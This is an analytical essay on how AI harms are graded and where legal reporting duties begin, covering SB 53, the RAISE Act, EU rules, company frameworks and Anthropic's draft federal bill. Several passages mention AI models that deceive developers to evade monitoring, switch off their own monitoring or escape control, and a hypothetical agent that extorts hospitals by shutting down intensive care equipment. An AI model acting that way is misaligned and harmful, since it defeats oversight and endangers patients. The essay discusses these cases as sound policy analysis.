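Experts and the public often rank dangers differently. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic compared how several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each year. Lay people could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but they also judged risk by whether a technology could cause a disaster or threaten future generations.

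Experts and lay people may agree on the facts and still give different grades. If experts know more about how a hospital's backup systems work, an assessor should prefer their estimate of how many people would die. But expertise in AI doesn't show that lay people are wrong to think losing the right to vote is worse than losing $10,000. Barnett and colleagues point out that expert and public assessments often differ, and that people who live with a technology may notice harms that experts overlook. It is reasonable to have experts estimate what would happen and a varied group, including likely victims, help decide how different kinds of harm compare.

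Ratings may vary less within the public than one might expect. Barnett and colleagues found no statistically significant differences by gender, race or age, but their sample of 109 people was small for such comparisons and included only US residents.

### Checks for an auditor

An auditor who has the ratings and the evidence can test a grading without repeating the whole study:

| Check | What the auditor does | Warning sign |
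|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Has new raters grade some cases without seeing the old grades | Low weighted kappa between old and new grades |
| Change the number | Multiplies the victims by 100 and changes nothing else | The grade stays the same although the case crosses an anchor |
| Name the harm | Asks each rater which harm led to their highest level | Raters chose the same level for different harms |
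| Move the anchor | Gives half the raters a slightly different anchor | Risks cross the threshold |
| Leave one out | Recalculates each average without each rater in turn | One person decides whether a risk crosses the threshold |
| Compare those who left | Looks at the first answers of people who dropped out | They were much more or less worried than those who stayed |
| Swap the AI model | Runs the same cases through a second model | The order stays the same but the levels shift |

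The auditor should also check that the rules for declaring agreement didn't change partway through. In the Delphi study, the experts' vulnerability ratings counted as a consensus if at least 90% were within one point of the median and more than a set share were exactly on it. That share is 60% in the main text but 50% in the supplementary material. The difference may be just a slip, but it could change which results count as a consensus.

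Finding severe incidents that a classifier missed takes more work, because a random sample contains so few severe ones. Suppose a database has 1,600 incidents and its classifier rates 40 of them severe. A random sample of 80 will include about two of those 40, too few to judge how well the classifier handles them. The auditor should read all 40, then sample the other 1,560 separately. If they read 100 of these and find no severe incidents, then by the rule of three, up to 3% of the 1,560, or about 47 incidents, could still be severe. Reading more reports at random would lower that limit only slowly. The auditor can find mistakes faster by searching the low-rated reports for words such as "died", "hospital" or "evicted" and reading the matches first.

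## Setting the threshold at which a duty begins

Lawmakers and companies have to choose the level of harm at which somebody must report, add safeguards or stop, because even a grade that passes every check doesn't determine what to do about the harm. Their choices range from one death to several thousand.

The best-known American threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. California adopted it in SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and New York State Senate's *S. 8828* amended the RAISE Act to use the same threshold. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents". Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can also sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how to comply with the Act. Among company policies, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has some of the clearest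 numerical thresholds.

| Rule | What is grave enough | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, "catastrophic risk" | A foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Assess the risk and publish how it manages it |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, "critical safety incident" | Harm on that scale; any death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; some deception by a model | Report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) |
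| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | Report within 10 days for a death, 2 for infrastructure and 15 for most others |
| EU Code of Practice, "systemic risk" | Large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, with no numbers | Assess the risk and keep it acceptable |
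| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Track the capability and add safeguards |

The American laws apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and the duty to publish applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If a model below the training threshold caused 500 deaths, neither law would require its developer to report them.

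### Four ways to become reportable

An incident can become reportable under SB 53 in four ways, and only one depends on the 50-person line that people usually use to summarise the law. An incident also counts if a person is hurt because someone stole or tampered with a model's weights, or because a developer lost control of a model. The fourth way requires no injury and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test set up to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

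The 50-person threshold applies only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. Case B, the chatbot that leaves 50,000 people with worse mental health, doesn't count because the chatbot did none of these things and there was no single incident. Case C wouldn't count even with 500 deaths if human hackers directed the attack throughout.

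Both laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form and risks from the federal government's lawful activity. The second exclusion resembles the one that removed military targeting from the stress test of AI incidents.

The threshold of 50 people is fairly new. An earlier version of SB 53, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, required more than 100 people, and TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports a threshold of 100 or more for New York's bill before it was amended. The number of people halved while the money threshold stayed at $1 billion, so the implied exchange rate doubled from $10 million to $20 million per victim. Neither rate is a price for a life, because people with serious injuries count the same as the dead.

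Each year, California will review its definitions of which models and developers fall under the law. The review doesn't cover the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds, so both will stay until the legislature changes them. Inflation will gradually lower the real value of the $1 billion threshold. At 3% a year, $1 billion will buy only about as much in ten years as $744 million does now. New York's regulator can recommend changes to any part of the state's law in a yearly report that starts in 2028.

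### An attack just below the line

Suppose a gang tells an AI agent to extort money from a chain of hospitals, then leaves it to work alone. The agent shuts down equipment in several intensive care units. Twenty patients die, 30 others suffer serious injuries, and property damage comes to $950 million.

The attack harmed exactly 50 people, and the law requires more than 50. The damage is $50 million too low. The two conditions don't combine either, although together the harms come to nearly twice what the law would require of one of them. On the most natural reading, the developer doesn't have to report the attack in California. (A lawyer could argue that the agent might easily have killed hundreds, so a catastrophic risk did partly come true. A cautious company would report it anyway.)

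Small changes to the facts make a large difference:

| Change | Reportable in California? |
|---|---|
| Another patient suffers a serious injury | Yes |
| One of the 30 injured patients dies | No, because the total is still 50 |
| Repairs cost $60 million more than expected | Yes |
| The agent had escaped its developer's control | Yes, even if it hurt only one person |
| The gang supervised every step | No, even if 500 people died |
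| The agent attacked twice, harming 40 people each time | Probably not, unless both attacks count as one incident |

The result in the second row comes from counting deaths and serious injuries together. Ten more of the injured could die without changing that result, which is odd for a threshold based on severity.

The deadline depends on what the developer knows. In California, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, the 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that a reportable incident has occurred. If doctors had confirmed 48 serious injuries and were still examining a dozen patients, the developer might well have to report before the count was final. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the developer must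 then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client note from the law firm Wiley.

### Europe's lower and broader thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, a single death caused directly or indirectly by an AI system is a serious incident, which the provider must report after establishing a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This duty applies to high-risk systems, such as software that decides who receives welfare benefits. A separate article requires reports from developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

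Case A, the stopped payments, shows how much this approach differs from California's. Nobody died and the agency repaid the money, but if the software discriminated against some claimants, its provider might still have to report a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. That part of the definition doesn't contain the word "serious", so it could cover anything from one unfair decision to the failure of the whole system. Without a minimum severity, regulators could receive many reports about small breaches, or very few because companies read the wording narrowly.

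Developers who follow the Code of Practice must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. California requires developers to report the same theft only once somebody is hurt. Five days is slow for containing a leaked file, but much better than waiting for an injury.

For systemic risks, the Code uses descriptions. A risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products built on a model. The Code then lists characteristics that contribute to a risk's systemic nature:

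- the risk grows with the model's capabilities;
- it grows with the number of users;
- it can materialise faster than people can respond;
- it can set off other harms;
- its effects are hard or impossible to reverse;
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

This is closer to a severity profile than to a threshold. It includes reversibility, which the American numerical thresholds leave out, but two developers could easily disagree about whether a risk qualifies. The Code avoids some of this disagreement by naming four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

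*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds that US bills share most of these categories but not the European concern with societal risks such as large-scale manipulation or rights violations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and Europe's systemic ones. Using one term shortens the document, but readers can't tell whether a "systemic" risk refers to 51 deaths or the manipulation of an electorate.

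### OpenAI's five criteria

Company thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, because a developer has to decide on safeguards before any harm occurs. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if it meets five criteria. The table applies them to Case B, treating the chatbot's influence on its users as the capability:

| Criterion | What it requires | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Met, if the chatbot caused the illness |
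| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful |
| Severe | A realistic scenario with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Met, if thousands of the 50,000 are gravely ill |
| Net new | An outcome that people couldn't bring about at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Arguable |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure could repair | Probably not met |

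The last criterion excludes harms that are both slow and fixable. A pathogen release meets it because deaths are irreversible. A cyberattack that stops a country's payments for a day also meets it, even if banks restore every transaction, because people feel the harm immediately. In Case B, the illness develops over months, treatment helps some victims and the company can change the chatbot, so the harm probably won't meet the criterion however many people it affects. Job losses and growing dependence on AI for decisions are likely to be excluded for the same reason.

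The argument for this is sensible, since a company can correct slow, fixable harms as it notices them. But a slow harm may be fixable only for a while, as with the benefits agency that gradually lost its caseworkers. A better test would be whether the harm will still be reversible by the time anyone is likely to notice it.

The other criteria also exclude some harms. "Measurable" excludes dangers that nobody knows how to test, however severe they may be. "Net new" can exclude fraud and harassment that people already managed without AI, unless AI makes them possible on a new scale or at a much lower cost. The excluded harms don't trigger the framework's strictest duties, though OpenAI still addresses them through usage policies and other safeguards.

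Those duties come in two steps. If a model reaches the High threshold, meaning that it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If it reaches the Critical threshold, meaning that it could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, the safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI uses the numbers to choose what to examine, but people judge whether the risk is acceptable. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders reviews the evidence and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy, and the company's leadership can reject the group's advice.

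These definitions come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach, but announced a rewrite in August, so anyone relying on the numbers should check for a newer version.

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies rely more on descriptions. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for models that could help create new kinds. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind asks whether a model would add to expected harm "at severe scale", without giving a number. Unlike OpenAI, it tracks harmful manipulation as a capability, so a model that could change many people's beliefs and behaviour might cross a threshold at Google DeepMind but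 not at OpenAI.

### How far one word stretches

OpenAI's "severe" harm starts at thousands of victims, while California's "catastrophic" risk starts at 51. Someone who assumed that catastrophic was the worse of the two would have them the wrong way round. The word "catastrophic" alone covers an enormous range:

| Who uses "catastrophic" | The least harm that qualifies |
|---|---|
| US military engineers | One death, or a loss of $10 million |
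| American aviation regulators | Two deaths, or the death of a pilot |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A risk of 51 deaths or serious injuries, or of just over $1 billion in property damage |
| The Delphi study of AI experts | Just over a million deaths, or a loss of $100 billion |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | About 800 million people affected |
| Existential risk studies, for an "existential catastrophe" | Permanent loss of humanity's potential, with no minimum number of deaths |

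The number of people grows by a factor of 800 million from the first row to the fifth. The last row depends on whether the loss is permanent rather than on how many people die, so it doesn't continue the series.

Each use makes sense in its own field, but confusion starts when a statement crosses from one field to another. SB 53, for instance, forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If a company announces that its model "poses no catastrophic risk", an investor may take this to mean that it won't end civilisation, while a Californian prosecutor will ask whether it could contribute to 51 serious injuries. (The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.)

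A company can avoid this by writing the number instead of the word, as in "we found no realistic way for this model to kill more than 50 people", which is also much harder to say without evidence.

### Choosing what to count

A duty can begin when harm occurs or when a precursor appears, such as a theft of model weights or a dangerous capability. Harm is easier to prove, since a hospital can count deaths. A precursor threshold lets people act earlier but produces more false alarms. If developers report 200 precursors a year and one in 100 would have led to serious harm, the regulator investigates 198 false alarms to find the two cases where it might prevent that harm. That may be worthwhile if each investigation takes a day, but may not be if each one stops a product for six months.

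The precursor still needs a definition that doesn't depend on the harm it is supposed to predict. SB 53's rule on deception doesn't meet this requirement, because the developer has to judge whether the model's behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Two engineers would find it easier to agree on whether a model switched off its own monitoring than on whether doing so demonstrated such a risk.

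Lawmakers also have to decide whether to count harm from a single event or a series. Limiting the threshold to a "single incident" keeps a company's unrelated accidents over a decade from being added together, but it also excludes one fault that kills two people in each of 40 hospitals on different days. SB 53 doesn't define where an incident ends. A rule like DORA's for banks, which groups failures with the same cause, would count the hospital deaths together but not the unrelated accidents.

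A threshold can be a number or a description. A number is clear but can give arbitrary results near the line, as the hospital attack shows. A description can cover cases nobody foresaw, but a company can read "serious" or "severe" to suit itself. A law can also combine the two, using a description as the rule and a number as a presumption. For example, it could require a report for any "grave harm to many people" and add that more than ten serious injuries always count. Companies would then argue only about cases with ten or fewer.

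Death and money thresholds can also classify the same event differently. OpenAI's definition implies a much higher dollar amount per victim than California's. If "thousands" of people means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, one victim corresponds to $100 million, five times the Californian figure. OpenAI's framework is therefore more sensitive to deaths than to losses, compared with California's. It also refers to "economic damage", which can include lost business, whereas the American laws refer to property. An outage that cost shops $5 billion in sales without destroying anything would be large economic damage but might not be property damage. New York's law expressly excludes falls in share value, so a developer whose shares lost $10 billion after a minor accident wouldn't have to report a catastrophe.

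Of these thresholds, only Europe's, with its references to fundamental rights and society, clearly covers harms other than death, injury and monetary damage. Someone designing a threshold to cover wrongful detention or lost votes has to write a separate condition, such as 1,000 people unlawfully detained for a day.

### High thresholds and low ones

A high threshold lets a small regulator concentrate on the most serious incidents. Suppose deaths in fatal AI incidents follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1 and a minimum of one death. Out of 1,000 fatal incidents, about 14 would kill more than 50 people, and those 14 would account for roughly two thirds of all deaths. Lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to 10 would produce almost six times as many reports but cover only a modest additional share of the deaths.

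High thresholds are also easier for companies to apply. Few developers will doubt that a disaster with 300 deaths is severe enough to report, but thousands might be unsure whether to report a customer's panic attack. If regulators receive too many trivial reports, they may also overlook a serious one.

That calculation depends heavily on the tail exponent, however. If the exponent were 2 instead of 1.1, incidents with more than 50 deaths would account for only 2% of the deaths, and a regulator who watched only those would miss the incidents that cause the other 98%. Nobody knows which exponent is closer to the truth for AI, and a regulator can't find out without reports of smaller incidents.

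A regulator may also act late. Small failures often have the same causes as large ones, so a fault that injures three people this year may be the only warning before it injures 300 next year. Starting in January 2027, California will publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents. An empty summary wouldn't mean that AI hurt nobody, because the summary would leave out a cyberattack in which an agent killed 40 people while under its developer's control.

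Much of this disagreement goes away if each duty has its own threshold. A duty is worth imposing when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. If a report costs a company and a regulator $20,000 in staff time and has a 1% chance of preventing a second incident of the same size, it is worth requiring for any harm above $2 million, which a single death easily exceeds. If taking a model off the market for a month costs $500 million and has a 50% chance of preventing the harm, it is worth requiring only for harms above $1 billion.

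The figures are invented, but the gap between them would remain even if they changed a lot. California requires reports to include only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. A threshold of 50 people is therefore hard to justify for reporting, unless the regulator can't read more than a few dozen pages a year. It is easier to defend for much more expensive duties. A law could require a one-page notice for any death and a full investigation for ten or more, and reserve the most disruptive measures for larger harms or for dangers that may become irreversible.

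### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated among members of Congress would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Politico obtained the draft and published it on 16 October 2026. Before circulating the draft, Anthropic had called for a power to block dangerous models in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, along with safeguards to prevent the government from misusing it.

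The draft's definition of catastrophic risk, quoted in Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), follows California's almost word for word. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, pointed this out in the company's defence and added that the threshold wouldn't free companies from liability or restrict the government's other powers. He is right about where the number came from, but California uses it to decide what developers must assess, publish and report, while the draft used it to decide when the government may stop a model. If a threshold should depend on how burdensome the duty is, California's use of the number is little evidence for or against using it in the draft.

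Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and make its own detailed case separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. According to Novara Media, officials would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

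Cimino argued for a demanding standard because a power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He compared it to the urgent orders that courts can already issue over dangerous workplaces or chemicals, and accepted that the standard mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. His concern deserves some weight, because a government could threaten to block a company's model for political reasons, and hospitals or businesses might depend on that model.

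Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that officials can weigh costs against benefits for ordinary dangers like those in workplaces, but a mistake with the most advanced AI may be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz concludes that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, and notes that even in workplace cases a court can issue a temporary order before hearing the employer. The threshold of 50 surprises Mowshowitz less, because such thresholds have always been a compromise between worried people who want them lower and an industry that wants them higher. Mowshowitz adds that the complaint that 50 is too high was just as valid when California adopted it.

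The word "imminent" probably matters more than the number, though critics had reason to dislike the number. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of killing 51 people next week, or about 31 on average. A second model creates the risk in Case D, a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people, or 10,000 a year on average. Case D's death toll would be 200,000 times the 50-person line, but the chance of it happening in any given week is about 1 in 50,000, and few judges would call that imminent. A court could then block the first model and not the second. Lowering the line from 50 people to ten, or to one, wouldn't change that result.

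The threshold number matters more for smaller incidents. An agent about to injure 30 people would fall below it however certain the injuries were, so officials would have to rely on other powers, some of which a federal law could remove. Anthropic's draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and Hashim notes that it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a House discussion draft from June. That draft also changed the definition of a critical safety incident and would have overridden, for three years, state rules on developing AI models. When one national threshold replaces several others, a mistake in it is harder to correct, particularly because Anthropic's draft gave the Commerce Department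 no power to set standards for what counts as a safe model.

The backlash against its leaked AI bill put Anthropic on the defensive (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*), and within days the company promised revisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino conceded that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

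One option is to set a lower threshold for short suspensions than for long ones. A court could suspend a model for 14 days on credible evidence of a large expected harm, even if the harm wasn't imminent, but require much stronger evidence to extend the order. If the evidence turned out to be wrong, the developer would have lost two weeks of sales and its customers would have needed a substitute for that time. The court could exempt hospitals and other users who had no substitute.
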